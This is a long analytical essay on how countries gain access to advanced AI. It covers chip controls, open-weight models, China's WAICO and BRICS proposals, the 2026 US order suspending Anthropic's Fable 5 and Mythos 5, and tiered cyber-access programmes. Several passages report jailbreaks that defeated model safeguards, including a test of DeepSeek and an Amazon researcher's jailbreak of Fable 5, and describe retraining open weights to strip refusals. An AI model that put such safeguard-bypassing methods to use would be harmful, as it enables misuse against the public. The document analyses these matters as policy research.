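O'Keefe adds that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. A country without enriched uranium can still run hospitals and schools much as before, but one without AI chips might eventually lose medical services, research and jobs. Wrongly refusing a country chips would therefore do more harm than wrongly refusing it uranium. Limits on chips may also become less effective over time if developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from smaller clusters, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken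 the case for his plan.

Politics may be the biggest obstacle. Chesterman argues that major international institutions have needed a crisis to bring them about, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki did for the IAEA, and that there is no comparable consensus on AI. Belfield is more hopeful because he thinks the leading states already agree that advanced AI could threaten their security, and he expects tests of new models to show how large the danger is. Chesterman does note signs in mid-2026 that cybersecurity fears following Anthropic's release of its Mythos Preview model were starting to change governments' calculations.

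Nuclear inspection developed slowly, even with agreement among states. They settled on the IAEA's model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, about 13 years after founding the agency. If AI inspection developed at that pace, a data centre that replaced its chips every four years would have replaced them three times before its first full inspection.

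## 2025 to 2026: open-weight models and China's offer to developing countries

A government that dislikes a supplier's security conditions can avoid most of them by downloading an open-weight model, because developers that publish their models' weights don't ask for inspections or location checks. The strongest open-weight models now come from China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised the industry by releasing one in January 2025. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper and more customisable competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic. China's government has made such models part of its diplomacy, which makes it harder for American suppliers to insist on security conditions.

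### What a downloaded model gives a country

Nobody outside a country can switch off a copy of an open-weight model that runs on the country's own computers, and sensitive data can stay there. A university can train the model further on local languages, since even a broad model covers few of them. Mistral Large 4, a French model, is meant to handle more than 160 languages, a small fraction of those spoken worldwide.

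Open weights also make testing easier. Kenya's AI Safety Institute could run its Kiswahili fraud tests on a downloaded model as often as it liked and look inside the model for the causes of a failure, without asking the developer.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't provide chips or engineers, and it doesn't make a service secure. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* points out that the operator still has to decide what the model may do, how long to keep data and how to run the servers.

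The developer can also keep some control through the licence. Mistral lets anyone use, alter and commercialise Large 4, but a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement. A Kenyan bank could run the model for its own staff, but a Kenyan cloud company would have to negotiate with Mistral before offering it to banks across East Africa.

### What it costs to run one

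Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 online on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 1,050 gigabytes of memory.

NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 1,128. Loading the model leaves 78 gigabytes for everything else, including the text of every conversation in progress. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once, so a few users with very long documents could fill that space.

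| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2,100 GB | 15 |
| One byte | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| Half a byte | 525 GB | 4 |

Storing the parameters less precisely lets the model run on fewer chips but can make its answers worse. Mistral publishes a compressed version for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, though all the examples in its documentation use eight chips.

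The model's design reduces the calculation needed to run it, but not the memory. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only four of them, plus a shared one, at each step, so about 52 billion parameters, or 5 percent of the total, are active at a time. But the next step may use different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

At an assumed $30,000 a chip, eight chips cost $240,000, not counting the server, electricity and staff. Renting them at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after 10,000 hours, which is almost 14 months of constant use. A university that needed the chips for only 2,000 working hours a year would pay $48,000 a year to rent them, compared with $60,000 a year if it bought them and used them for four years.

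The health ministry that paid $42,000 a month for hosted access might save little by running the model itself on rented machines. Its million queries a month were in a language that needs three times as many tokens as English, so a machine would have to write about 570 tokens a second on average, day and night, and far more at busy times. The ministry would also want a second machine in case the first failed. Two would cost about $35,000 a month, and the engineers who looked after them could easily use up the remaining $7,000. Control would be a better reason than saving money for the ministry to run the model itself.

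One cheaper option is a small model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. It needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. It is much weaker than the largest models but may be good enough to sort complaints or summarise forms. Another option is to pay a cloud company to host an open-weight model. The government gives up some privacy, but it can take the same model to another provider if the company withdraws and the licence allows it.

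### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Mistral Large 4 is newer than both estimates. Mistral claims it has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and acknowledges that Chinese open models score higher. These comparisons cover only open models, so they don't show the size of the gap between the best open and closed models.

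The delay for a poor country is probably longer than four months. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, most of which are in English, so a model that matches an older rival on those tests may still be worse in Hausa. Governments also need time to buy machines and check a new model. If that takes six months, a ministry's service will be ten months behind when it opens.

### The security objection

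The main objection to open weights is that a developer who finds a mistake can publish a safer version but can't make people replace the copies they already have.

Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate measured among open models, but that figure applies to the model as published, not to retrained copies.

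Some models also start with weak protections. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a matter of wording or grading.

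#### How much risk does a release add?

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what criminals can already do. A new model changes little if they can get similar help from an older one.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and only marginally better at biology than existing open models. This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the finding applies to a model from mid-2025.

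The argument from added risk also weakens when developers use it repeatedly. If each new model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, each release looks harmless by comparison. Ten releases later, the best open model is 2.6 times as capable as the first, and nobody has asked whether the total increase was safe.

Another reply is that developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted learning the missing material, even after further training on 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use such information if a user supplied it in the request. The method suits biology better than hacking, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, while hackers use the same programming skills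 as any software engineer.

Cyber risk is therefore the harder case. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. If the British estimate is right, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will appear in a downloadable one between May and August. Withholding the closed model gives defenders those months to repair their systems.

Defenders can also use open models. A bank in Lagos could search its own software for flaws without showing the code to a foreign company. This argument is strongest for organisations with security staff. A rural hospital with one technician may face more attacks without being able to use the models for defence. Global Majority countries would probably gain more from open weights than rich countries would, but they are also less able to cope with the damage.

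The EU's AI Act takes a middle course. It spares providers of genuinely open models some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training used a very large amount of computing. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines have been possible since August 2026. Providers may still publish a model that poses systemic risk, but they must assess its dangers first. This is a reasonable rule because nobody can reverse the decision to publish.

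The evidence supports openly releasing small and specialised models, as well as large ones that add little to what is already available. It provides much weaker support for releasing a model that is the first to have a dangerous ability.

### China's diplomacy

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which stressed national sovereignty and treated AI as a global public good. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it published a 13-point action plan that supports open-source communities and assistance for developing countries with infrastructure and skills. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

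Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

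| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Pakistan, Oman, China, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Brazil | Dominica |
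| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), but it didn't name the newest one. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and population. By ordinary population figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. India, Nigeria, the United States and every European Union country are missing from the list.

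The organisation reaches countries that earlier groups left out. Ten of the 13 African signatories, all but Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, appear to have been party to none of the seven initiatives that the UN advisory body counted.

#### What the organisation can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is to match members' needs with suppliers, build skills, support open-source work, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and align its work with the UN's. None of these functions obliges China or anyone else to provide chips or models.

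A Council of member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of members present. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if everyone at a minimum-size meeting votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras worries about the case in the first row, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. He calculates that one vote could then pass a decision, and that 13 votes could pass one with 29 members. Both numbers are slightly too low for a two-thirds majority, unless someone abstains. But he is right that a three-member organisation could set its early rules before most signatories had joined.

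China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti, a Russian news service. The date of entry into force is unclear. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, dates both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it to 26 November. The agreement could have taken effect that day only if a third country had ratified it, and Klerk.ru doesn't name one.

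Funding could matter as much as votes. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A large Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a programme that promotes its products, and the Council would have to decide whether that counted as distortion.

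Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules, which could influence the UN's talks on AI. The functions he lists make this look unlikely, since they include aligning rules and sharing good practice, which governments can do voluntarily.

Signing a text that one country promoted isn't full participation by Okolo and Raji's standard. Still, unlike countries that only adhere to the OECD's principles, members get a vote on what the organisation does next. That vote doesn't extend to what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases.

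#### What members want from it

Public statements so far are vague. *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Ethiopia's technology ministry as saying that joining reflects the country's commitment to AI and international cooperation. The article reports no promise of computing power or money for Ethiopia.

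Iran has been more specific. At a meeting in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the meeting WAICO's first summit. Iran is under American sanctions and can't legally buy advanced American chips, so it has more reason than most members to want another supplier, but China has had few advanced chips to spare.

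Training is the most concrete part of the offer. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. He also proposed AI application centres with ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A thousand places a year would give WAICO's other 37 founding members about 27 each, and fewer if China spreads them across all developing countries. For Lesotho, 27 places a year would make a real difference if they produced well-trained engineers, but not if they were for week-long seminars.

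### The BRICS proposal

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, Xi proposed an open-source AI community that would help members develop and use large language models. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα προτείνει κοινότητα ανοικτού κώδικα AI στους BRICS* (2026) describes this as the first of five initiatives. The others include a shared cloud platform, help with automated factories and an alliance to train engineers, with mutual recognition of their qualifications. InfoCom notes that Xi's speech left out the international debate about AI's safety risks.

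The summit's joint declaration calls in general terms for cooperation on access to AI resources, with attention to safety and security, but doesn't mention the open-source community or the cloud platform. Stan concludes that the pitch "did not carry the room". That may be too strong, because the declaration came out on Saturday and Xi made the proposal on Sunday. But diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, so China either didn't seek a mention or failed to get one.

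Xi had also invited BRICS members to join WAICO. Seven of the 11 members InfoCom names are among the 37 known signatories, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not. India is paying for its own models and computing power and wants to avoid relying on foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and can put the proposal forward again.

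### Would a country become dependent on China?

A downloaded Chinese model creates less dependence than hosted access to an American one. It can run on American chips in a domestic data centre, and its developer can't turn it off. But if the proposed BRICS cloud platform's computers were in China, or Chinese companies ran them, a member country's health service could lose access in a dispute, as it could with an American provider.

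Dependence can also build up through standards and training. If WAICO coordinates technical standards around Chinese products and the engineers it trains learn mainly on those products, changing supplier later will be expensive. SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and leaves open whether its members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The American AI Exports Program carries a similar risk.

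The supply of new models isn't guaranteed either. Officials discussed limits on overseas access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered open-weight models but produced no decision. Nine days after the report appeared, Xi called for openness and sharing at the Shanghai conference. Webster warns against treating that call as a final choice, because Xi demanded security and control in the same speech. He thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these aims.

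#### Censorship

China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. The American evaluation of DeepSeek found that its models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models. This bias hardly matters in a tool that advises farmers, but it does in one used for tutoring schoolchildren or reporting news. Western models are also biased, as Singapore's tests showed, though no comparable law requires American developers to avoid criticism of their government.

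Users can undo some of this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Open weights let a newspaper remove a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, just as they let a criminal remove its refusal to write malware. But a slanted summary of a border dispute is much harder to notice than an outright refusal, especially in a language that few testers read.

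#### The American alternative

The United States has no equivalent of WAICO, but it has open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them, partly so that American models would become a world standard. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models the next month under a licence that lets companies sell access to them without asking permission. A Kenyan cloud company would therefore have more freedom with gpt-oss than with Mistral's larger and newer model.

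Having several suppliers helps only if a government can switch between them. A ministry that keeps its local-language data and test questions separate from any one model can retrain a French or American model if China stops releasing new models. It could also download the strongest models now, before any of these countries changes its policy. It couldn't run them yet without chips, but it could store 1.05 terabytes on an ordinary portable hard drive.

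## 2026: who may use the strongest models

A country can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but it can use the strongest closed models only as a hosted service. In 2026, access to some of these models became a national security decision because they had grown very good at finding flaws in software. The American developer Anthropic limited its best model to organisations it selected, and the US government later barred all foreigners from two newer models for 18 days.

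### Project Glasswing

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the owners of important software fix it before attackers had similar tools.

On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also announced about 150 new members, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

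Anthropic didn't name the countries. Business Today (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only Global Majority country on the list. The Free Press Journal gives the same 14, probably from the same report, and its headline refers to only a "few" Indian entities. NDTV, relying on one unnamed source, reports that these entities include providers of critical infrastructure.

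"More than 15" means that at least two countries are missing from the list. One may be the United States. African, Latin American or Southeast Asian countries could also have been included without any public record, but it is unlikely that many were.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and blocked most cyber work, while Mythos 5 had some of those blocks removed and went to selected users.

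The US Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so most customers could move to a weaker one.

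| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US companies and institutions regained Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide |

The order followed a warning from Amazon. One of its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the technique was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also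 said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which makes the official case hard to assess.

The letter of 26 June covered a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The first group consisted entirely of US organisations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Nigerian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but Nigeria's central bank could not. Rich allies also lost out. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days.

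To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. DW reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Foreign organisations did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately. Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by MLex (2026) that the model was cleared for release to US organisations and that it would "coordinate with the government" on expanding access to others, including international partners. The government therefore still had a say in foreign access after the licence requirement ended. *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Head Topics' repost of an Australian newspaper report, says that the ban was partly reversed "after a couple of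 months". That is wrong for the order itself, but it may reflect a longer wait for Mythos in Australia.

### How an export control reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the power to require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

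To apply these powers to Anthropic's service, the department had to make three legal claims:

1. The model itself is a controlled technology. Earlier rules had dealt with model weights or source code.
2. Anthropic "releases" this technology when the model answers a foreign user's prompt.
3. A release to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. US rules do contain such a provision, known as a "deemed export", but it covers only technology and source code.

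The second claim is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees the model's answer but never its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

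The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet US rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The distillation argument also applies to nearly every hosted model, so it doesn't explain why the order covered only these two.

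The order was also much wider than the military-intelligence provision it cited, which concerns particular countries. The order covered every foreigner, including, for example, a nurse in Ghana. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether the order was lawful.

Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to such controls. For 18 days, foreigners could therefore use a powerful downloadable model more easily than one kept on American servers.

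### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

An online account usually shows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. From these details, a provider cannot tell an Indian engineer in Texas from an American one, or an American in Nairobi from a Kenyan.

Business customers' users are even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that foreign staff may reach a model through sales software or coding tools that send it requests automatically. Anthropic would have needed every such customer to check its own users, but the order left no time to arrange that. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic switched off both models because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality.

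American customers lost Fable 5 too, so they also had a reason to press for a quick reversal, which may have helped foreign users. If developers learn to verify nationality, a later order could cut off only foreigners, and it would probably face much less opposition in Washington.

### "Trusted partners"

The order came three days before the G7 summit in the French town of Evian. Leaders there discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the partners could be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. When the summit ended, he said he expected progress in the following weeks.

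Whether the United States trusts whole countries or individual companies matters a great deal to the Global Majority. If it trusts countries, a well-run Kenyan payments company is excluded unless Kenya qualifies. If it trusts companies, the Kenyan company could apply on its own, but smaller firms in allied countries would also have to show that they can be trusted.

Reuters' first report, carried by Arab News as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), said the plan would let G7 countries strengthen their defences. India's prime minister attended the summit, and Egypt and Kenya supported the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), but this did not entitle any of the three countries to use the models. Chatham House warns that a scheme limited to certain countries will increase fears of a gap in capability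 and cybersecurity between countries with and without access.

OpenAI used the same phrase in a different sense on 26 June, when it announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the US government. The government had asked for the limit without issuing an export order. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release, reportedly down from 90 days in the original plan. In September OpenAI again limited access, saying that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

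A voluntary limit of this kind is less disruptive than the June order because customers don't lose a service they already use. But it is harder to challenge, because a foreign bank that was never on the first list has no official decision to appeal.

### The rules by December

Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the program's three tiers above ordinary access. The last column shows how often the model Claude Opus 5.5 completed simulated cyber operations under each tier's safeguards.

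| Access | Main uses | Who can get it | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, searching one's own source code | Any customer | 0% |
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers | 8% |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems the user may test | Organisations only | 68% |
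| Specialized | Testing power grids, telecoms, interbank transfers and government networks | A limited group, reviewed with the US government | 67.6% |

The figure for Specialized Access comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) and is the model's success rate without safeguards. Anthropic ran the test itself, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. The results show that a developer can give different users very different levels of ability from the same model. They are weaker evidence about skilled attackers who try to get around the blocks.

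The October programme is an improvement for defenders outside the countries that joined in June. Universities, non-profits and small security firms can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. The reported criteria don't include nationality, so a university security team in Accra might get in, but knowing whether such teams do would require a public list of members by country.

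The top tier, which covers the systems a national cyber agency would most want to test, is harder to access because applicants have to go through a review involving the US government. An Indonesian agency might hesitate to tell a foreign government which of its networks need testing.

The programme also requires Anthropic to retain users' data to watch for misuse. For a power company, this data could include a list of unrepaired flaws in its grid. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, but a small utility may lack the staff to run it.

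The public still gets the strongest models only in restricted form. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone on 9 November, but Mythos 5.2 only to selected organisations. Three weeks later it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector teams through Amazon's cloud service for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

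Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have also needed licences for advanced chips since November, and none of them is on the Financial Times list. Their security teams may have joined since then under the October rules.

### Shared flaws, unequal defences

Governments, banks and hospitals around the world use many of the same operating systems, browsers and network devices, so a flaw in one of these products endangers nearly every country. For the same reason, a country can benefit from a tool it can't use. If a Glasswing partner in California finds and repairs a flaw in a browser, people in Malawi can install the same update.

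Weak cyber capacity matters most at the last step, installing the update, which is up to each user. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. Suppose they need two days to turn an update into an attack. A bank that installs updates after three days is then exposed for one day, while a hospital whose only technician takes 60 days is exposed for 58.

Finding flaws faster means more updates, and more work for that technician. Project Glasswing probably makes the world safer overall, but in the short term it could increase the danger to organisations that are slow to update. Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider "Cyber Mission" in October, it said the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

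Nobody abroad is likely to look for flaws in software written for one country, such as Zambia's tax system or a local bank's payment app. Such software becomes more secure only if someone in the country has a suitable tool or can hire a person who does, while attackers can use any capable model they can get. This gap is more serious because, as the UN panel found, the Global South has less capacity to withstand attacks.

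Glasswing's results suggest how much of the benefit stays with its partners. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, while Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which anyone can use for free, found another 5,500 by October. Only about 4 percent of the total came from those scans. This share understates the benefit to outsiders, because many partners sell products around the world. The partners' count is also incomplete because it comes from a survey of only some of them, and they didn't all classify their findings in the same way.

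Securing open-source software is the easiest way to help countries without access, because nobody has to decide which of them to trust. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a $35 million fund for their security, or about $6,400 for each of the 5,500 flaws. That may be generous for a one-line correction, but the fund won't cover much if the scans keep finding thousands more flaws and volunteers have to check every report.

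### Restriction or wider access?

Anthropic said in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities. If that is right, opening Mythos to everyone would have given criminals access to it as early as defenders, and attacking one flaw is often easier than repairing all of them.

Admitting more users also creates more accounts that someone could steal or abuse. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an account stolen or abused in a given year. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one case is 18 percent, and with 2,000 it is 86 percent. But Anthropic can close a hosted account, and it can admit more customers without giving any of them the weights, whose theft would be far worse.

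The main argument for wider access is that restriction works only for a limited time. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The British estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months suggests a similar period. An organisation still waiting for approval in December might face attackers with comparable tools before it had searched its own systems.

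Very few defenders had such tools in the first months. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations, at most about 0.1 percent of that number, had been offered them by June.

The June order made this worse. More than 100 security researchers objected that it was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Chatham House says that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis. It also says that limits on release do not slow the development of stronger models.

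A short pause can still be reasonable when a developer learns of a jailbreak and nobody yet knows its extent. The government could have suspended Fable 5's cyber functions for everyone while experts tested the report. Instead, its order barred foreign users from using Fable 5 even for tasks that had little to do with the danger, such as translating a letter.

For Mythos, the evidence favours restricting access at first but expanding it quickly. Verified defenders should not have to wait for safeguards that may never be perfect, and each month of delay uses up some of the time that the restriction was meant to give them. The case for unrestricted public release is weaker, because most people do not need the ability to break into infrastructure such as power grids.

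### Who should get access first

A programme that can't admit everyone needs a rule for choosing. The possible rules favour very different countries.

| Rule | Who gains most | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people exposed | Global software companies and very large countries | Small countries with their own systems |
| Alliance with the United States | Europe, Japan, Australia | Most of the Global Majority |
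| Ability to pass vetting | Organisations with established security teams | Those that most need help |
| Payment | Rich companies | Public services in poor countries |

Anthropic's figure of 100 million people exposed is sensible for a browser or an operating system. But only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, so in most countries even the complete failure of the national power grid would affect fewer people than that. Twelve of the 16 belong to the Global Majority, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, yet India is the only one of those twelve on the Financial Times list. New Zealand, with about five million people, is also on it. Countries on the list must therefore either supply software to many people abroad or have qualified for another reason.

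A better rule would count how many people access would protect. In this invented example, each organisation faces some yearly chance of a serious breach:

| Applicant | People exposed | Chance without the tool | Chance with it | Expected number protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser company with a strong security team | 500 million | 1.0% | 0.9% | 500,000 |
| Mobile-money operator with a small team | 40 million | 8% | 5% | 1.2 million |

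The browser company has far more users, but the mobile-money operator would gain more from the tool. Nobody knows these percentages precisely, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate their weakness. A reviewer could still ask simpler questions, such as whether anyone else already searches this software and whether the applicant can repair what it finds. The second question matters because an organisation without engineers might end up with a long list of flaws it could not fix.

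**Alliance.** Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, said in November that the United States should not have withheld Mythos from Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. A rule based on alliance is quick to apply because allies already share secrets and have ways to investigate leaks. All 14 countries on the June list except India and Switzerland are American allies or Five Eyes members, although many of the world's large software and infrastructure companies are also based in those countries.

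Whether a country is a US ally is a poor guide to how much its institutions need access. A hospital in Bolivia poses no greater threat to the United States than one in Belgium, and criminals who break into the Bolivian hospital's computers can use them to attack others. Basing access on alliances makes more sense for intelligence agencies, which might use the model to attack, than for hospitals and water companies.

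Any rule requires some vetting, since a developer has to know who is using the tool and whether they are allowed to test a given system. But organisations with weak security are the least likely to pass, and other offers that make access conditional on security have the same circular problem. A regional incident-response team could pass the review once and then scan software for several countries. Its member countries would have to trust it with information about their software's flaws, which neighbours with a border dispute may refuse to do.

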